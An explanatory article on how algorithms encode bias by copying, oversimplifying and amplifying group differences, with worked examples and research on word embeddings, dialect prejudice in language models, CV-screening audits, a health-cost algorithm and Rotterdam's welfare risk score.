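# How Algorithms Encode Bias: Copying Social Norms, Oversimplifying Social Patterns and Amplifying Small Differences

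## What algorithmic bias is, and three ways it arises

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system's output, accuracy or effects systematically deviate from a standard such as the truth, equal treatment or the law. Computer science, law and philosophy all study it. It can arise in systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and in search engines and language models that shape how people see one another. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two of the best-known cases: face-analysis software that performed much worse on dark-skinned women, and a court risk score that wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

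Developers seldom intend biased results, which arise in three ways as these systems learn from records of the real world. When a system copies bias, its output shows about the same difference between groups as its training data. When it oversimplifies, it replaces real variation among people with an average, a crude rule or a stereotype. When it amplifies bias, the difference between groups is larger in the output than in the data.

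### How a model learns

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. If a company wants software to sort job applications, each past applicant is one example. The features are the recorded facts about that person, such as a degree or years of experience. The label is the answer the software must learn to predict, here a manager's note on whether the applicant was suitable. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula, called the model, until its predictions come close to the labels. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, point out that arguments about "the algorithm" almost always concern the finished model, not the procedure that produced it.

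"Close" needs a measure. A loss function J gives each prediction a penalty, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Training searches for the model f with the lowest average penalty over all n examples, where x stands for an applicant's features and y for the label:

average loss = (1/n) × [J(f(x₁), y₁) + J(f(x₂), y₂) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model's average error rate can be low even if the model does badly on a small group. Suppose one group supplies 95% of the examples. A model that errs on 4% of that group and 40% of everyone else has an average error rate of 5.8%, which is lower than that of a model that errs on 6% of everyone.

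Features and labels are often proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else. Nobody can observe creditworthiness, so lenders use a credit score. Court risk tools use arrests in place of crimes, but the same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily.

Many models output a score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.70 turn out positive. An organisation that needs a yes or a no picks a cut-off to turn each score into a decision.

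### Error, disparity and injustice

Much of the disagreement about algorithmic bias arises because "bias" has several meanings. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, and add that a system can deviate from a statistical standard while meeting a moral one. Three senses matter most: statistical error, disparity (a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is unjust) and injustice.

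Disparity, error and injustice can each occur without the other two, as the example of a tool that predicts prostate cancer shows. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) uses the disease as an example of a harmless inequality, since it is naturally more common in men's hospital records than in women's. A tool that reflects this fact shows a disparity, but no error or injustice. If the tool overstated every man's risk by two percentage points, and doctors knew this and subtracted them, there would be an error, but no disparity between groups of men and no injustice. A clinic could also use perfectly accurate scores to turn away the men who would cost most to treat, at the same rate in every ethnic group. This would be unjust even though it involved no error or disparity.

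Disputes over algorithmic bias tend to involve accurate data about an unjust world. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, the objectionable social structures that even accurate data record. For example, a perfect measure of crime would have no statistical bias, but it would still reflect social injustice, including choices about what counts as a crime. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give a milder case. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that figure, but measurement can't determine whether it should. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

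Some researchers therefore give "bias" and "fairness" separate meanings. *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a 2021 survey of search and recommendation, reserves "bias" for facts about a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement of those facts.

### Three pathways in one hiring dataset

Suppose the company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women. The only feature on file is whether the person's work history contains a break. Managers rated 60% of applicants with unbroken histories suitable and 40% of those with a break, for both men and women. But 400 of the men had unbroken histories, compared with only 250 of the women. Managers therefore rated 280 of the men (56%) and 250 of the women (50%) suitable. These percentages are the groups' base rates, meaning how common the predicted outcome is within each group.

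| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' "suitable" ratings (the data) | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| Model's average score | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| Share above a cut-off of 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Same cut-off, with the reason for the break on file | 88% | 70% | 18 points |

A model that fits these records well gives a score of 0.60 to everyone with an unbroken history and 0.40 to everyone else. The scores are calibrated to the managers' ratings, and their averages reproduce the six-point gap exactly. The model has copied the managers' pattern of rating, so if they marked people down for a break even though those people did the job just as well, the model does the same. Leaving gender out of the file did not prevent this, because a break is a partial proxy for gender.

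More data would not prevent this bias either. Suresh and Guttag contrast two imaginary projects. A medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women adds more women's records, and the model improves. A colleague whose model underrates female job candidates also adds more women, but the model does not improve because the new examples use the same kind of human ratings as the old ones.

Next the company invites every applicant with a score above 0.5. Only people with unbroken histories pass, which means 80% of the men and 50% of the women. The cut-off has turned a gap of six points into one of thirty. This is amplification, and it can happen without anyone intending it, because a cut-off at 0.5 also yields the most correct predictions with these scores. Of the applicants whom managers had rated suitable, the cut-off rejects 14% of the men and 40% of the women. The false positive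 rate, the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags, is 73% for men and 40% for women. A false positive here is an undeserved interview, so men benefit from this error more often. The error rates differ even though the scores are calibrated, which is one instance of a wider conflict between definitions of fairness.

Oversimplifying is harder to see in the table. Of the 350 applicants with a break, suppose 140 had spent it on training, with the same share among men as among women. Managers rated 98 of these suitable (70%), compared with 42 of the other 210 (20%). The file records only whether an applicant had a break, so the model gives all 350 people a score of 0.40, which is too low for those who trained and too high for the rest. Scoring the two groups separately would not change the average score for men or for women. But once the company records the reason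 for the break, the people who trained pass the cut-off, and the gap between the shares of men and women who pass shrinks from thirty percentage points to eighteen.

Comparing the disparity in a model's output with the disparity in its data helps distinguish copying from amplifying. A disparity of about the same size suggests copying, and a larger one suggests amplifying. Oversimplifying may leave the gap between group averages unchanged, so detecting it requires a second check for variation among people that the model has lost. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* applies the first comparison to medical software, and defines amplification as predictions with a greater disparity than the underlying data contain. A formal measure exists for this comparison, but any version of it depends on the baseline. If applicants with career breaks really did the job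 equally well, the true gap was zero, and even a faithful copy of the data exaggerates it. The baseline must therefore be the labels that the model trained on, and whether those labels are right is a separate question.

The invented company's software combines all three pathways. It copies the managers' view of breaks, treats two kinds of applicant as the same, and then widens the gap with a cut-off.

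### Older ways of dividing the subject

Earlier schemes mostly sort biases by where they enter a system. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) names three kinds. Pre-existing bias is already present in society or in the designers. Technical bias comes from the technology itself, as when a small screen hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when people who cannot read have to follow written instructions.

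Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calls this classification a good starting point but too coarse for current debates, and applies it to Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes during car rides to help a city plan repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the app favoured their roads. This bias fits all three categories, since one could blame an inequality that predated the app, the app's dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between the expected and actual users.

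Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias: the training data, the choice of which information to use, the statistical processing, transfer to a new context, and misreading of the output. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may pick up local driving customs, which is a training-data bias if the car is meant for the whole United States. If a car built for American roads is used in Britain, where traffic keeps left, the bias comes from the transfer. Danks and London also note that developers sometimes add one bias on purpose to offset another, for instance by training a healthcare system on data that reflect a desired distribution of care rather than the current one.

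The most detailed of these schemes is Suresh and Guttag's list of seven sources of harm, which follows the stages of building and using a system. The three pathways span those stages because they describe what happens to differences between people as a system turns data into output.

| Source of harm | An example from Suresh and Guttag | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias: accurate data record an unequal world | Word associations learned from text link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men | Copying |
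| Representation bias: the sample contains too few of some people | About 45% of the photographs in the ImageNet collection come from the United States and 1% from China | Mostly oversimplifying |
| Measurement bias: a proxy is crude, or works differently across groups | Arrests stand in for crimes; grades stand in for a student's success | Copying (arrests) or oversimplifying (grades) |
| Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones | General language tools misread Chicago teenagers' tweets, taking a local rapper's lyrics for threats | Oversimplifying |
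| Learning bias: a modelling choice widens gaps in performance | Shrinking a model to save space costs most accuracy on rare kinds of example | Amplifying |
| Evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the users | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks | Fits badly |
| Deployment bias: people use the system for something else | Judges use a score for reoffending to help set the length of a sentence | Fits badly |

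Evaluation bias doesn't fit the three pathways well because it hides a disparity that arose elsewhere. On the benchmark with 4.4% dark-skinned women, a program could fail on every one of them and still score above 95%. Deployment bias concerns how people use an output, which may be a faithful copy of the data. It fits the pathways only when that use changes the size of a gap or the data from which a later model learns. Measurement bias can also change later data, so it fits less neatly than the table suggests. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory where managers watch one site more closely, record more mistakes there and therefore watch it more closely still. The flawed measurement becomes part of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from, and the gap can grow with each round.

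### Can an algorithm be biased, or only its data?

In June 2020 a tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a blurry but recognisable photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the outcry on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He argued that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He then had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time.

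*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* agrees with LeCun, blaming the bias in Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm on its training data and not its computations. The system penalised applicants from women's colleges after learning from a workforce that was 60% male, with upper management 74% male. A more general argument is that an algorithm is a mathematical object and, like a hammer, has no values. Fazelpour and Danks reply that developers optimise almost every algorithm for some measure of success, and that whoever chooses the measure decides which results matter more.

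The dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means. Stinson grants that mathematics alone cannot discriminate, but uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order, for example, is harmless at a conference registration desk. But in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, who were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The delay did not come from a faulty dataset, though a defender of LeCun could still answer that people chose the rule and failed to hire enough teachers.

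That answer works less well for k-means. This standard method sorts data points into a fixed number of clusters by minimising the total distance from points to cluster centres. Stinson reports a demonstration with one large, spread-out group and one small group some distance away. When set to find two clusters, the method puts both centres inside the large group and treats the small one as stray points. A small change to the objective gives each group its own centre. The data are identical in both runs, so the difference must come from the algorithm.

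*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment that comes closest to separating the bias in the data from the bias added by training. Fifty people judged whether arrays of faces looked more happy or more sad, and chose "sad" 53% of the time, although only half the arrays were sad. An image-recognition network trained on objectively correct labels reached 96% accuracy and showed no bias. The same kind of network, trained on the people's answers, called 65% of new arrays sad. LeCun is right that this bias originated in the data, since the network trained on correct labels showed none. But the people's answers were biased by only three percentage points, and training added another twelve. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, calls the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset "surprisingly sticky"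 and argues that if design choices affect harm, changing them may be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

Saying that a bias comes only from the data describes much copying fairly well, but it describes amplifying poorly. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, because a team can gather a skewed dataset in good faith or choose a harmful objective through negligence.

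In *Bias in the Machine?*, Arriagada-Bruneau (2026) argues that bias is a condition that social institutions and technical systems produce together, not a discrete flaw in the data or the model. She notes that performance gaps can persist even with balanced data, and wants organisations to manage bias continuously instead of declaring it fixed. She is right that correcting a dataset may not be enough, but a team still needs to know where bias arises to choose the right repair. The heart-attack model needed more women's records, while the hiring model needed different labels.

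## How models copy social norms from text and images

The hiring software in the previous example copied managers' ratings, which the company had recorded on purpose. Language and image models learn mostly from web pages, books and photographs that people made for other purposes. They still pick up social norms, because norms affect which words and pictures appear together.

### From word counts to associations

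Researchers first measured this kind of copying in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. An algorithm computes a word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Nurse" and "doctor" get similar vectors because both often occur near "hospital" and "patient". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

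Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used cosines to build the Word Embedding Association Test. The journal *Science* published the work in 2017. Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "female" and "family". The embedding version needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

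s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

In a small invented example, each vector holds two numbers, which count how often a word occurs near "meeting" and near "dinner". "Office", the only word in A, occurs near "meeting" but never near "dinner", while "home", the only word in B, occurs near "dinner" but never near "meeting".

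| Name | Near "meeting" | Near "dinner" | Cosine with "office" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 12 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Amy | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | 5 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.92 | −0.54 |

The average of s is 0.369 for the men's names and −0.369 for the women's. Dividing the difference, 0.738, by the standard deviation, 0.406, gives an effect size d of 1.82, close to the maximum of 2. But four names are weak evidence, because there are only six ways to split them into two pairs, so chance alone would produce the most extreme split one time in six. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used eight names for each gender, which allows 12,870 splits. They got almost the same effect size, 1.81, and chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than one time in 1,000.

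The word vectors came from GloVe, a standard embedding method, trained on 840 billion words of web text. GloVe counts how often words appear near each other and compresses these counts into 300 numbers per word. This compression strengthens patterns that are faint in the raw counts, so an association may be stronger in the vectors than in the text.

The test found harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones (d = 1.50). It also found that typically white American names were closer to pleasant words than typically Black names were (d = 1.41). The result was similar for names from a 2004 field experiment, in which employers offered 50% more interviews to applicants with white-sounding names on otherwise identical CVs.

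These effect sizes may be too high. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. A comparison with employment records is more persuasive because it checks the associations against independent data. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared each word's association with female terms to the percentage of women who did that job in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. For names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

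### When an accurate association does harm

The same procedure therefore picks up both facts about employment and prejudice about names, and nothing in the vectors separates the two. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as bias with harmful consequences, and argue that identifying it requires knowledge of the society. In their example, a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of the words would score a review lower if the actor had a typically Black name.

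The link between nursing and women accurately reflects how many nurses are women, but it doesn't help an employer assess a man's application for a nursing post. The share of men among nurses has no bearing on how well he would do the job. Accurate associations become harmful when a system uses them in place of better information about a person.

Some associations in text and images don't match reality. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied this using age because official records provide true values for comparison. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Among celebrities whose ages are public, women in pictures from the film database IMDb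 were 6.5 years younger than men on average. In UTK, a collection of faces for training image software, the gap was 5.1 years.

The census comparison is fairly coarse because figures for age and gender together exist only for whole industries, but it still shows some reversals. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but younger in Google's images.

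Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles). They also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names that were equally familiar and suggested similar ages. On average, the invented applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. The researchers call this amplification because ChatGPT spreads the distortion to many more people. But they did not show that the gap in the CVs is larger than the one in ChatGPT's training data, so "copying" is the safer description.

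### Dialect prejudice

A classic word embedding has one fixed vector per word, whereas a language model estimates the probability of each possible next word from all the text before it. A language model can therefore associate traits with a way of writing, even if the text never names a group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English. They adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in different dialects. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which was translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says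 … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "lazy" and "brilliant". The prompts never mentioned race and the paired texts meant the same thing, so any difference had to come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues ran the test on 12 versions of five models. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans explicitly, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers compared these lists with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The models' associations with the dialect were most like the stereotypes of 1933, and even less favourable, while their explicit statements about African Americans were most like those of 2012.

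The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect can change a model's answer, but they don't measure how often it would change a verdict, because a real court would have far more evidence.

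Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text full of random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not account for the stereotypes. The likely source is web text, which includes parodies of Black speech.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which dialect six models tend to write, not how they judge its speakers. All six rated standard English as the more probable continuation, even after a passage in African American English. Results were mixed in a multiple-choice version. After such a passage, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3 picked African American English 63.4% of the time.

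### Models that pass explicit tests

The contrast between open statements and hidden associations extends beyond dialect. Psychologists call a bias explicit if people state it when asked, and implicit if it appears only in indirect measures. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on explicit tests. When a question about two people didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose between them in 98% of cases.

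They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect task. Each prompt listed some words and told the model to write one of two group names after each, for example "girl" or "boy". The score adds up how far the two resulting lists fit the stereotypes:

bias = (share of the words given to group a that fit its stereotype) + (share of the words given to group b that fit its stereotype) − 1

The bias score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Across 33,600 prompts, the eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger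 models tended to score higher.

Bai and colleagues also tested models' decisions. In one scenario, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. GPT-4 was more likely to assign the management workshop to Ben. Prompts that produced stronger word associations also tended to produce more stereotyped decisions, although this is partly by design, since both tasks used the same groups and themes.

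GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time. When asked only about a female student, it nearly always agreed that she should study science. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds the same effect for dialect, with more bias when a model rates two versions of a tweet together than separately. A forced choice between two people turns even a slight leaning into a definite answer, so it is a sensitive way to detect an association but a poor guide to how much that association matters when a neutral answer is available.

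### Why preference tuning leaves associations in place

All eight models had gone through preference tuning, which trains a model further to give answers that human or automated raters prefer. Raters often compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters almost always reject an answer containing a racial insult, so the model learns to produce such insults rarely.

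Associations are much harder to remove this way. Suppose a model suggests the job "cook" for the writer of a tweet in African American English, and "professor" for the writer of the same tweet in standard English. A rater who sees only one of the two prompts has no reason to object, because neither answer is offensive. Noticing the disparity requires comparing answers across many matched prompts, which raters don't normally do, so training doesn't correct it. Developers also often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which helps preserve whatever the raters didn't object to.

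Hofmann and colleagues found evidence for this account when they compared GPT-3 with its tuned successor, GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' open statements about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of their dialect associations barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two commercial models may differ in more than their tuning. Filters that remove racist web pages before training have a similar weakness, since they catch open racism much more easily than a pattern spread over many mild sentences.

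Tuning does not always remove open bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Completions from nearly all the untuned models, and from some of the tuned ones, favoured the "we" group and disparaged others.

In some tests, tuning has made implicit bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares a model before and after tuning on a task that pairs "black" and "white" with negative words, where random pairing would choose "black" half the time. The untuned model chose it 64.1% of the time and the tuned model 91.4%. But when the prompts included names that indicated race, the tuned model's figure fell to 38.5%. According to the paper, tuned models treat an ambiguous "black" as a colour and not a race, so they don't apply the restraint they learned about race. Bai and colleagues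 also found much less bias with African names than with the word "black", so their most extreme results may reflect associations with colour words as much as with people. They offer another hypothesis, which they did not test, that raters' side-by-side comparisons strengthen bias in relative judgements.

### Language models that screen CVs

How much this matters in practice depends on how models make real decisions, and the best-studied decision is whom to interview. Auditors give a model CVs that are identical except for the name or another sign of identity. They copied this method from field experiments on human employers. In one, researchers sent out more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

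Audits of language models have reached conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these audits. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three embedding models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

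Differences between the prompts explain some of this. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared after they added realistic context, and in another study acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request. But Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same prompt to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, so prompt differences cannot explain their results. They built 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs, with one typically white and one typically Black name in each pair, and asked the models to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

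The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, treated both applicants alike in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as in the field experiment. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black names. The gender results changed direction similarly. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points; positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male names.

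| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning first overcorrected the bias in the training text and has since moved toward neutrality. Overcorrection is plausible, because a model is unlikely to learn to favour Black applicants from text full of old prejudices. Models that favour Black names also tend to favour women's, as one would expect if the same training shifted both. But the audit doesn't compare tuned and untuned versions of any model, and its only evidence for the older bias is one model from 2023.

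The evidence for a move toward neutrality is weaker. OpenAI's models fit that trend, as GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and the later GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. But two other recent models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1, favoured Black names by 1.04 and 1.60 points. Model size may also matter, since the small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest gap in that direction, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear gap.

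The result also depends on what the model is asked to decide. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 CVs into versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups and asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the men's versions got higher estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates as an ordinary recruiter averaged $899 more for men. A model can thus favour men in pay even when other models from the same period favour women for interviews. One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, so a model that has learned about the real pay gap may reproduce it.

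The studies also signalled identity differently. Gao and colleagues changed only the names, but Keita and colleagues also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. For the senior expert, that effect was detectable in only one of four models.

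Applicants' age could be another hidden difference between audits. When Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT score the CVs it had written, older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. An audit of entry-level jobs, like the one by Gao and colleagues, might therefore find an advantage for women that would shrink or reverse for senior jobs.

Names also make race and gender unusually easy to recognise. The results in *Aligned but Blind* suggest that tuning works mainly when a group is recognisable. If so, a model could treat Black and white names equally and still mark down an applicant whose cover letter contains African American English, which an audit that changes only the names would miss.

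## How models copy past decisions through labels and proxies

The language models in the hiring audits learned mostly from text that had nothing to do with hiring. Employers, hospitals and government offices can also train a model on their own records. The labels in those records often reflect what the institution did rather than what was true. For example, a company's files show whom it hired, not who would have done the job well. Researchers call a systematic difference between the label and the truth "label bias".

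Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, and 200 people in each group need a specialist. Doctors refer 160 of the 200 in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B, and they refer nobody else. The hospital then trains a model that predicts these referrals perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a specialist | 200 | 200 |
| Patients whom doctors referred (the label) | 160 | 100 |
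| Patients whom the model selects | 160 | 100 |
| Share of patients in need whom the model misses | 20% | 50% |

The model can score 100% when the hospital tests it on other patients' referrals, because those referrals contain the same bias as the training data. The hospital could detect the problem only with separate information about who needed a specialist.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

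For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had that kind of information about a commercial algorithm used across the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

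The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

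Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and medical records. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

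Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 per year. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poverty made it harder for some patients to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudice also reduced care.

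Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients lost places. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used illnesses that patients had during the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

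In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
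| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. After accounting for risk scores, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test, and the researchers and the company still had to build the change into a future version.

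Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Rotterdam's welfare risk score

Labels that are correct for every person in the data can also mislead if an institution chose those people in a skewed way. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the last version of the model and its training data. The model combined 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

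The city investigated an average of 1,000 people a year, choosing those with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

The training data labeled each person "yes fraud" or "no fraud" based on an earlier investigation, and "yes fraud" included honest mistakes. About half the people had a "yes" label, although random checks found violations among only 21% of recipients. Outside the random checks, the city had chosen many people because of anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups, or the model's own earlier scores.

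Lighthouse Reports explains how such choices can create a false pattern. To use invented numbers, suppose investigators find violations in 50% of cases that begin with a tip and 20% of cases from group investigations, for women and men alike. If tips account for 80 of 100 cases against women but only 20 of 100 against men, the records will show violations by 44 women and 26 men. A model trained on these records would treat being a woman as a sign of fraud, even if every label was correct.

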